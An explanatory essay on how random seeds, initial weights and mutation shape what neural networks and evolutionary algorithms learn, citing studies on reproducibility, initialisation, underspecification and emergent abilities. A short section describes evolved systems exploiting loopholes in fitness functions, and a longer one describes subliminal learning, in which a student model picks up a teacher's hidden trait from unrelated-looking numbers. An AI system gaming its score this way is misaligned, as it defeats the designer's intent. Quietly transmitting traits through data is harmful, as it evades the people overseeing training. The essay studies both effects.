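# How random initialisation and mutation produce behaviour that designers did not specify

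## Random numbers, learning systems and what a designer specifies

Neural networks and evolutionary algorithms are computer programs whose designers do not write out the solution to a problem. A designer supplies a task, a rule for scoring attempts at it and a procedure for improving on earlier attempts. The procedure runs, often for a very large number of steps, until the scores are good enough or the computing budget runs out. Random numbers, or numbers that pass for random, determine where the search begins, and in evolutionary algorithms they also supply the changes that turn one attempt into the next. The resulting systems sometimes behave in ways that nobody specified or foresaw. To judge whether this novelty comes from chance, or is a sign of a mind in the machine as some people believe, one has to know what the random numbers are, where they enter the search and what the designer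 has fixed beforehand.

### Seeds and replay

Computers usually get these numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random, rather than from a physical source of chance. A toy version multiplies a number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. The result is the next number in the sequence, and the starting number is called the seed. Seed 1 gives 8, then 11 (because 5 × 8 + 3 is 43, which leaves 11), then 10, then 5. Starting again from 1 gives the same sequence, while seed 2 gives 13, 4, 7, 6.

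The pattern in this toy generator is easy to spot, because it visits each number from 0 to 15 once and then repeats, and its output alternates between even and odd. Practical generators have less obvious patterns and far longer cycles (the Mersenne Twister, a popular design from 1997, repeats after 2^19937 − 1 steps), but the seed still fixes the whole sequence. Anyone who has the program, the data and the seed can therefore in principle replay a run, meaning one complete execution of training or evolution, and get the same result to the last digit, including any step that an onlooker might call a choice.

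In practice, replay often fails. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for the widely used neural-network library, does not guarantee identical results across software releases or types of machine, even with identical seeds. The main cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 10^20 to 0.1 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the huge sum. Subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Neural networks consist largely of long sums, which parallel hardware splits into pieces, and different chips split them differently.

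In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result each time on one machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result bit for bit on different hardware. A training run can be deterministic without being reproducible. They also point out that one seed produces three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple graphics chip, because each has its own random number generator. They therefore forced a single order of addition everywhere and computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. These measures slowed training somewhat, but allowed them to train a language model of 1.61 billion parameters in a way that lets an outsider replay and check any training step on a single machine.

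Thinking Machines argue that replay fails in language models already in use because the server processes a varying number of requests together. This number, the batch size, changes the order of addition inside each request. A popular alternative explanation is that parallel processors finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable order. This happens in some operations, including a common one in training, but a graphics chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data returns identical bits every time. Thinking Machines gave a language model one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, on a setting that always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". After the engineers made the order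 of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Image generators behave similarly. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in *Reproducible by Seed?* and found that exact reruns matched bit for bit, but the same prompt and seed usually gave a different image when the model generated it in a batch instead of alone. In both studies, variation that looks random to a user has a definite cause that the user cannot see and the seed does not record.

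### Neural networks and evolutionary algorithms

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying, adding and applying simple fixed functions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error, a measure of how far the output is from the desired one. Suppose a network with a single weight w should return 6 when the input is 2. Its output is 2w, and the designer measures the error as (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is 16. The slope of the error, called the gradient, is −16 there, so increasing w slightly reduces the error. Gradient descent moves w in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign, by a small fraction of the gradient's size. With a fraction of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8 and the error drops to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer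 to 3. Training a real network repeats this cycle over many examples, updating millions or billions of weights at once.

Evolutionary algorithms need no gradient. They work on a population of genotypes, which are strings, programs or lists of numbers that encode candidate solutions, such as the numbers that control the joints of a simulated legged robot. A fitness function scores each candidate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of measuring how far such a robot walks before it falls. Selection keeps or copies candidates according to their scores, mutation randomly changes the copies, and the cycle repeats with the new generation. Mutations don't tend to be improvements, so any direction in the process comes from selection, whereas each update in gradient descent is calculated to reduce the error just measured. The paper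 also describes systems without an explicit fitness function, in which digital organisms compete for resources such as processor time and those that copy themselves persist.

Random numbers set a neural network's initial weights before training and are used again during training to shuffle the examples. Researchers can vary these separately, as Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) did in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, using a "model seed" for the initial weights and a "data seed" for the order and grouping of the examples. Their networks were trained to compress and rebuild patterns from a physical model of magnetism. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) used the same seed to vary both initial weights and data order across 45 new training runs of language models. When one seed controls both, comparing two runs does not show whether the initial weights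 or the data order caused a difference between them.

In an evolutionary algorithm, random numbers typically generate the first population and determine which parts of a genotype mutate and by how much. They often also help to choose the parents, with fitter candidates more likely to be chosen. Language models also use random numbers after training, when they generate text. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, then uses a random number to pick one, a step called sampling. Sampling can change what a model writes on a given occasion, but it does not change the weights. A different draw of initial weights or a different mutation can lead to a different system.

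The designer limits how much the random numbers can affect the outcome. Weinmann and Klopotek group the components of a network's training into the data and how it reaches the network, the class of models (the available operations and how they connect), and the optimizer that updates the weights. The counterparts in evolution are the encoding of the genotype, the permitted mutations, the fitness function and the selection rule. All of these heavily constrain the outcome, and they may contribute more to a result nobody intended than the random numbers do.

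### Behaviour that nobody specified

People use "unexpected behaviour" for things that have little in common. Sometimes the specification works and the search produces what the designer wanted, but by a method the designer had not thought of. For example, a robot may learn to walk with a gait that no engineer would have proposed.

In other cases, a behaviour scores well by exploiting a loophole the designer did not intend. If the fitness function measures only distance covered before falling, a robot that throws itself forward in one long lunge could outscore a robot that takes a few careful steps. Evolutionary searches have found many such loopholes. They exist because the score does not fully capture the designer's intention, and random numbers can at most help the search find them.

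A third possibility is that two systems earn the same score, and even give the same outputs, while working differently inside. The one-weight network above has a single solution, w = 3. If the network instead has two weights in a row, so that the output is the input times the first weight times the second, any pair whose product is 3 is a solution, such as 1 and 3, or −1.5 and −2. All these pairs have the same error. With small steps, gradient descent from two small positive weights ends in a positive pair, and from two small negative weights in a negative pair, so the initial weights determine the signs, which the designer did not specify.

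Trained networks show this at a larger scale. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) covers 30 networks that researchers trained independently on parity, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but their circuits differed. The researchers copied the activity of a few units from a network's run on one sequence into its run on another, and checked whether the output switched to the answer for the first sequence. They measured the size of the circuit that carries the answer as the smallest set of units that reliably produces this switch. In one network, the circuit shrank from four units to three between two points in training, while accuracy stayed within one sequence of perfect.

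*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a starker contrast between networks from an open-ended evolutionary search and networks trained by gradient descent to generate the same image. The gradient-trained networks had a disorganised internal structure that the evolved ones largely lacked. The two groups differed in the whole search procedure as well as the random draws, so the comparison is evidence that networks with the same output can work differently inside, but not that changing the seed alone produces differences this large.

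Hidden differences of this sort can appear later, when a system is given inputs unlike those it was trained on. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), researchers trained models with five seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the data. Both kinds of seed affected accuracy on unfamiliar data to a similar degree, but neither affected accuracy on familiar data, so a designer who tested only familiar cases would have had no reason to expect the variation.

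Lehman and colleagues also define surprise in terms of expectation, as observing an outcome that differs significantly from what was expected, whether the expectation came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. They call surprise in this sense "a feature of the experimenter's subjective experience". The same result from the same program may surprise one researcher but not another who has seen it before. Surprise therefore depends on the observer as well as the system, which makes it a poor measure of any property of the system alone.

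People can be surprised by an algorithm they wrote themselves, even though a computer follows its instructions exactly. Lehman and colleagues explain this with a well-known result from computer science, that the outcome of many programs can be learned only by running them. Even with the toy generator, few readers could name the tenth number after seed 1 (it is 3) without working through the steps. A program with no random numbers can still surprise its author, and using random numbers does not always make the outcome unpredictable. The one-weight network, for example, ends up at 3 whatever random value it starts from.

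Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. A loophole looks obvious after someone has explained it, so readers may conclude that the experimenters were careless. The paper asks readers to allow the experimenters some leeway because they are generally well placed to report their own surprise. This seems fair, though an experimenter recalling an old project may also misremember what they expected at the time. The organisers also chose the stories as a "greatest hits" from 90 responses to a call for anecdotes. The collection is good evidence that evolutionary algorithms surprise competent people, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody submitted the runs that went as planned.

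## Why neural networks start from random weights

The one-weight network ends at 3 from any start, so starting from a random weight has no benefit. Larger networks usually start from random weights because they have hidden units, which sit between the input and the output and have their own weights. If all the units in a layer start with the same weights, gradient descent updates them identically at every step, and a layer of hundreds of units can do no more than a single unit could.

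### Breaking the tie between identical units

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight and applies tanh, a smooth function whose output is always between −1 and 1. This gives h₁ = tanh(w₁x) and h₂ = tanh(w₂x). The output is y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the outgoing weights, and the error is ½(y − t)² for a target t. By the chain rule, the gradient for w₁ is (y − t) × v₁ × (1 − h₁²) × x, and the gradient for v₁ is (y − t) × h₁. The formulas for the second unit have the same form.

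Suppose x = t = 1 and all four weights start at 0.5. Both hidden units then output tanh(0.5), about 0.46. The network's output is also about 0.46, so y − t is about −0.54. The gradient for w₁ is −0.54 × 0.5 × 0.79, or about −0.21, and the gradient for w₂ is the same because every number in its formula is the same. The two outgoing weights each have a gradient of about −0.25. After one step the weights have changed but the two units are still identical, so every later step also changes them equally. More data would not make them differ, because both units receive the same data.

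If w₁ starts at 0.6 and w₂ at 0.4, their gradients are about −0.19 and −0.23, and the outgoing weights' gradients are −0.29 and −0.21. The first step slightly narrows the gap between w₁ and w₂, but the outgoing weights, which began equal, move apart. With very small steps, the units can't become identical later either, because v² − sinh²(w) stays constant for each unit throughout training (sinh is the hyperbolic sine), and it starts at −0.16 for the first unit and 0.08 for the second.

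Starting with every weight at zero is worse. Both hidden units output 0, so the gradients for the outgoing weights are 0. The gradients for the incoming weights are also 0, because each has v₁ or v₂ as a factor. The error is ½, but training can't reduce it because every gradient is 0. If the output also had a bias, an adjustable constant added to the sum, the network could learn to give a constant answer, but the hidden units would still contribute nothing.

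*Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, makes the same comparison with 16 hidden units. The largest difference between the gradients of any two units is 0.00 with constant weights and 0.09 to 0.21 with random weights, depending on the software library.

The units need to differ, but the differences need not be random. The values 0.6 and 0.4 above broke the tie, although no random number generator produced them. The wiring can also break it. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) covers sparse networks in which each hidden unit connects to a different set of inputs, so no two units are interchangeable. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, would also separate identical units, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*, whereas gradient descent alone never could. Random initial weights are an easy way to get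 millions of different values without deciding in advance what each unit should do.

### How large the random numbers should be

The designer still has to choose how widely the initial weights spread around zero. This matters most in deep networks, because each layer changes the size of the signal passing through it. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In a ReLU network with 256 units per layer, each layer multiplies the average squared gradient by about ½ × 256 × τ², where τ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. If τ is 0.01, the factor is 0.0128, and nine layers shrink the average squared gradient by a factor of about 10^17, so the early layers hardly change. If τ is 1, the factor is 128, and nine layers enlarge it by a factor of about 10^19. A single update then changes the weights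 so much that the next calculation overflows.

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), Glorot and Bengio investigated why gradient descent from random initial weights worked so poorly in deep networks. Part of the trouble was the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose average output is not zero. With random weights, it could drive the top hidden layer into saturation, where a unit's output barely responds to its input. They also proposed a rule for setting τ², the variance (average squared distance from the mean) of the initial weights. When a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight, the variance of the sum is nτ² times that of the inputs. Keeping the signal's variance constant on the way forward therefore requires τ² = 1/(number of inputs), while keeping the gradients' variance constant on the way back requires τ² = 1/(number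 of outputs). Their rule is a compromise between the two, τ² = 2/(inputs + outputs).

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) adapted this reasoning to ReLU. ReLU replaces the negative half of the values with 0, which halves the average squared signal, so the weights need twice the variance, τ² = 2/inputs. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the standard deviation rises from 0.0625 to about 0.088. Under the 2010 rule, the average squared signal halves at each ReLU layer, and only about a thousandth is left after ten. The paper reports that networks with more than eight convolutional layers (a kind used for images) had difficulty learning when the weights started with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, and that 30-layer networks could learn with the new rule but not with the 2010 rule.

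Dive into Deep Learning compares the three choices of spread on a network with ten hidden layers that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten categories. After ten passes through the data, the fixed spread of 0.01 gave 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The 2010 rule gave 81% to 85% and the 2015 rule 85% to 87%, across versions of the code for four software libraries. The choice of spread determined whether the network learned at all, while new random values under the same rule changed accuracy by a few percentage points at most. Four runs per rule are too few to measure how much the particular random values matter in general, but they suggest that the spread matters more for this network.

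Both rules apply only at the start of training, so they do not keep signals in range as the weights change. Very deep networks therefore also use normalisation layers, which rescale the signals at every step, and residual connections, which give signals a path around each layer.

### Which solution training reaches

Suppose training gives the first hidden unit an incoming weight of 0.6 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and the second 0.4 and 0.7. The network computes 0.5 tanh(0.6x) + 0.7 tanh(0.4x). Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes all four numbers in the list of weights but only reorders the sum, so the output is the same for every input. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits this permutation symmetry to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen. It also covers a symmetry particular to tanh. Reversing the signs of both a unit's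 incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the output, because the two minus signs cancel.

Two tanh units have two orderings and four combinations of signs, so eight weight settings produce the same function. A layer of n units has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) if no two units are the same, as *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) specifies. For 256 units this is about 10^507. Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point, so the initial weights help determine which of these equivalent settings it reaches. For example, training from 0.6 and 0.4 gives the same result as training from 0.4 and 0.6, but with the two units swapped.

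A tiny change in the starting weights can change the result of training. With the two weights in a row, for example, the final signs depend on whether both start just above or just below zero. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions and illustrate it with a ball on the peak of a gable roof. They argue that it is one reason researchers who can inspect every weight during training still don't fully understand how the weights develop. In their view, removing the sensitivity would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of this opacity may be permanent.

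It is still unclear how much of the difference between two trained networks comes from relabelling their units. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), networks trained on the same data from different initial weights end up with very different weights but compute similar functions, and the weights may turn out to be close once the units are matched up. Relabelling can't explain every difference, because it can't turn a circuit of four units into a circuit of three, and one of the parity networks described earlier had both at different points in training. Runs with different seeds can also behave differently, which relabelling never causes.

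The initial weights do not always decide the solution. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock) and varied only the order of the examples. With two fixed orders, the networks reached 99.5% accuracy on unfamiliar sums within 487 and 659 passes over the data. With ordinary reshuffling, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes over the same data. The successful networks represented numbers as waves, and the main frequency matched the structure of the ordering for every set of initial weights tested. This evidence comes from a preprint by one researcher on one narrow task.

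### A trace of the start after training

Initial weights can still matter after training has changed them. The clearest evidence is subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires a trait of a "teacher" model from data that seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in July 2025.

The simplest version uses a network that reads handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it with 100 seeds. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits using only the first ten outputs, but the spare outputs also changed because they depend on the same hidden units. They then gave the student the teacher's initial weights and trained it only to match the teacher's three spare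 outputs on images of random noise. The student received no digit images or labels during training, but it classified 55.28% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested whether the student picks up the teacher's digit skill because both start from the same weights. In their one-hidden-layer network, the student scored 75.16% when it started from the teacher's initial weights, but 9.52% when it started from different ones. A student with no imitation training scored 8.37%. The score was also 8.37% when they froze the hidden layer and trained only the weights into the spare outputs, but it was 73.11% when they trained only the hidden layer. The digit skill therefore reaches the student through the hidden weights that the digit outputs and the spare outputs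 share.

A short derivation explains why a shared start helps. Let s be the shared initial weights and d the change that training made to the teacher, whose weights are now s + d. Let J, the Jacobian, be the table of slopes at s, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each output the student has to match. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately Jd. The student's error is half the sum of the squares of these differences, so the first step of gradient descent is ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.

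The inner product of two lists (found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results) is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. The inner product of the student's step with d is ηdᵀJᵀJd, which is η times the sum of the squares of the entries of Jd. A sum of squares is never negative, so to first order the student never moves against the teacher's change. For example, if a single output has slopes 1 and 2 for two weights and d is (3, −1), then Jd is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, and the student's step is proportional to (1, 2). The student's second weight goes up although the teacher's went down, but the inner product of (1, 2) with d is 3 − 2 = 1, which is still positive.

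If the teacher's change d was a single small gradient step on digits, it points in the direction that reduces the error on digits. A student step with a positive inner product with d then reduces that error too, even when the student trains on noise images. The inner product is zero only if Jd is zero, meaning the teacher's change had no first-order effect on the outputs being matched. Each spare output adds a row to J for every image, so more outputs capture more of d. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that students became much more accurate as the number of spare outputs rose from one to ten.

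The derivation's guarantee covers only the first training step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that the imitation gradient and the digit gradient were weakly aligned on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). When they removed from each update the part that reduced the digit error, accuracy fell to 10.14%, though the student learned to match the spare outputs as well as before. The weak alignment, repeated over many steps, was therefore enough to cause the transfer.

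The guarantee fails if the student and teacher start from different weights. Let g be the gap from the student's initial weights to the teacher's. The student's step is then proportional to JᵀJ(g + d), with J measured at the student's own start. The inner product of this step with d contains an extra term, the inner product of Jg and Jd, which can be negative. With the same slopes and the same d as before, let g be (−4, 1). Then g + d is (−1, 0), the step is proportional to (−1, −2), and its inner product with d is −3 + 2 = −1. The student's outputs get closer to the teacher's, but its weights move against d, the change the teacher learned. The gap between two random draws can also be so large that slopes measured at one point are a poor guide to slopes at the other. Permutation symmetry makes this worse, since a hidden unit in one network has no particular relation to the unit in the same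 position in another.

### Language models with different starts

In most experiments on language models, the teacher and student start from the same pretrained model, which has already had its long initial training on text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual design. Researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982, and fine-tune (further train) the student on the results. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of about 7 billion parameters, and then asked the student for its favourite animal 2,000 times. The student chose the cat in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

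The trait appears to depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing this direction from the prompted teacher as it produced the numbers eliminated nearly all the effect, and adding it to an unprompted model was enough to produce the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share the internal structures that link a preference to a pattern of numbers. If training on similar data doesn't create the same structures in both models, those structures can only come from shared initial weights.

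In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this by varying the initial weights and the pretraining data separately in two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. They had to retrain two Pythia models because the published versions had the same initial weights, though they were supposed to differ. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured the typical gain among those students. In the table below, "shared data" means the same data order for Pythia and the same collection of texts for OLMo.

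| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia: students above every control | Pythia: median gain (percentage points) | OLMo: students above every control | OLMo: median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was far stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model, but it exceeded chance in every condition. Sharing only the initial weights increased transfer in Pythia. In OLMo, it produced no more transfer than sharing neither weights nor texts, and less than sharing the texts. A common random start is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning in language models, although the digit experiment failed completely without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often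 came after long fine-tuning that also damaged the student's general language ability, so those figures may not apply to ordinary use.

Part of the explanation may be that a different model can easily pick up some of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at random, preserving only each number's frequency. Within a single model, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Two models pretrained on similar text may well link the same numbers to the same animals, whatever weights they started from.

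## How behaviour differs between runs with different seeds

Networks that differ only in their seed can score alike on familiar inputs but behave differently on unfamiliar ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, from different seeds. The copies had similar test scores but generalised very differently. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification presents challenges for credibility in modern machine learning* (2022). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere.

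### Two rules that fit the same data

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is the correct rule, or to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. Both rules give the right answer for every question in the training data. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the wrong rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

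The training data also contained statements for the model to copy, and 90% of these had a structure that favours the correct rule. Of 80 six-layer models trained from different seeds, most scored 100% on sentences that separate the two rules, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. Some seeds led to the wrong rule even when all the copied statements favoured the correct one. The three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%. The researchers think these models were too small to learn either rule properly.

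*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained 270 networks to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. The training strings fitted both a counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets) and a nesting rule (every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one). The string "))((" passes the counting rule but not the nesting rule. On strings like this, most networks came close to following one rule or the other, but a small group based their answers only on the first bracket. That shortcut would fail on half of the invalid strings in data like the training set, yet these networks were at least 99% accurate on such data. The researchers suspect that the shortcut is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

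The number of layers and weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, had more influence than the seed on which rule a network learned. No single-layer network learned the nesting rule from any seed, while networks with two or three layers could learn either. The architecture limits which rules a network can learn, and the seed can affect which of those it learns.

### Success and failure on longer sums

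Seeds can also determine whether a network learns a general method. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task learnable, they had the networks write the answer starting with the units digit, and added hints marking each digit's position. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

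Researchers trained networks from 200 seeds at each size. In one set of experiments, they kept six layers and varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer (an attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens the network draws on at each position). In another, they kept eight heads per layer and varied the depth from 1 to 12 layers. The smallest networks all failed on longer sums. At many larger sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly failed and another that mostly succeeded.

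The successful cluster appeared abruptly, at two heads in the width experiments and three layers in the depth experiments. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity the task requires. Beyond this minimum, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually with size, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The most common result stayed close to failure until a larger size, then jumped. In a related counting task with 250 seeds per size, single-layer networks of every width failed on sequences of length 60, although they were almost perfect on the training lengths (up to 30).

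### How a gradual change can look like a jump

Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems to appear suddenly as models get larger. They have usually plotted one run per size, or the average of a few, which can make a gradual change in the probability of success look like a jump.

Suppose runs at five model sizes, from smallest to largest, succeed with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and that successful runs score 90% while failed runs score 0%. The average score over many runs rises steadily with size, from 9% to 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%. With only one run per size, each point on the plot is either 0% or 90%. There is a 57% chance that the plot starts at 0%, jumps to 90% and stays there, which looks as if the ability switches on at a particular size. There is a 41% chance that the score drops at least once as the models get larger. In the remaining 2% of cases, the plot is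 flat.

In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, performance improved smoothly with network size for some seeds and abruptly for others, although the data and training settings were the same. Seed 93 gave the most abrupt improvement and seed 205 the smoothest. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't make the points on a curve comparable, because the initial weights it generates for a small network have no meaningful relation to those it generates for a larger one.

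Average accuracy across runs can fall while the successful runs improve. In the counting task, as a four-layer network was widened, average accuracy fell over part of the range of widths, then rose again at larger widths. It fell because fewer runs succeeded. Among the runs with more than 50% accuracy, the average rose across the whole range.

### Whether the scoring rule creates the clusters

All-or-nothing scoring can also create an apparent jump. If a network has an independent 90% chance of getting each of 40 digits right, it gets the whole answer right only 1.5% of the time. With a 99% chance per digit, it does so 67% of the time. Some researchers have argued that many supposedly emergent abilities are artefacts of this kind and disappear under a more gradual measure.

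Zhao and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule alone had split the runs into two groups. They measured loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct token a lower probability, taking the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaging it over the test sums. This measure has no threshold between right and wrong, but the runs still formed clusters. The scoring rule alone therefore did not create the two groups, and the seeds produced networks that differed in how well they could add long numbers.

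The researchers looked for the same pattern in larger language models, where training hundreds of copies from scratch would have cost too much. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, using 80 separately randomised copies for each mixture.

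When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored around or above 25%. All copies of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around or above 25% with 10% MMLU data. The number of these larger copies is unclear, because the main text gives 80 and an appendix gives 20.

The loss on MMLU questions confirmed the clusters at 10%, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The loss on the general training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so the split was specific to the multiple-choice task. But a model would also score 25% by guessing, so for many runs "success" meant only that the model had learned to give one of the four permitted answers. Runs that scored well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. Most of each network was already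 trained and identical across the copies, so this experiment can't show how much complete training runs of a large model would vary.

### When a skill appears during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied complete training runs of smaller language models, using Pythia models of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten runs per size, with copies of the model saved throughout training. One test prompt contained a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. They counted the skill as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

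Some runs of the smaller models never learned to complete the string, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size learned to do it at different times, though larger models learned earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this rise.

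Baherwani and colleagues compared the last saved copy of the network that lacked the skill with the first that had it. In the later copy, one attention head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. They then ran the earlier copy with its weights unchanged but with attention patterns from the later one. Transferring the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. In another test, the model had to end a sentence in which John gives something to Mary with the word "Mary". At the end of the sentence, one head put much of its attention on "John" before the skill appeared and most of it on "Mary" afterwards.

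The transfer shows that the missing attention patterns held the model back, but it doesn't explain why the model found them earlier with one seed than with another. A simpler task with a known solution gives a possible reason. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict 16 output bits, each the parity of three of the 16 input bits. For each output, the network had to find the right set of three among 560 possibilities. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped whenever the network found another set. Networks trained with different seeds found the sets in different orders and at different times.

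When Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores for the correct inputs, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. The bonus also helped when each output depended on eight of the 16 bits, which can be chosen in 12,870 ways. Training finished in under 1,000 steps with the bonus, whereas the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it. Adding attention heads also improved the results. The researchers suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, so a network with more heads is more likely to find it. If this is right, the seed affects when a network learns the task because it determines where these searches start or which examples the network sees during training.

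The language tests covered only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The researchers mainly used one prompt per skill, but found that the exact step at which a skill appeared depended on the prompt as well as the run.

### Measures that hardly change with the seed

Many measurements vary little between seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times with the same settings. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images. To test whether some seeds produce better classifiers, he split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02% better than average on the other, so their advantage was almost entirely luck with particular images.

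The runs gave different answers to individual images. For example, 36.2% of them classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, about 22.0% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.8%. Errors of this kind largely cancel out over thousands of images, so runs that make different mistakes have nearly the same overall accuracy. Jordan found larger real differences between runs when training was unstable or the test data differed from the training data.

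Pythia models trained with different seeds also have similar overall scores but vary in their answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 runs across five sizes and found only two outliers in accuracy, both at 410 million parameters and both with sudden spikes in loss during training. But runs with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when two models agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

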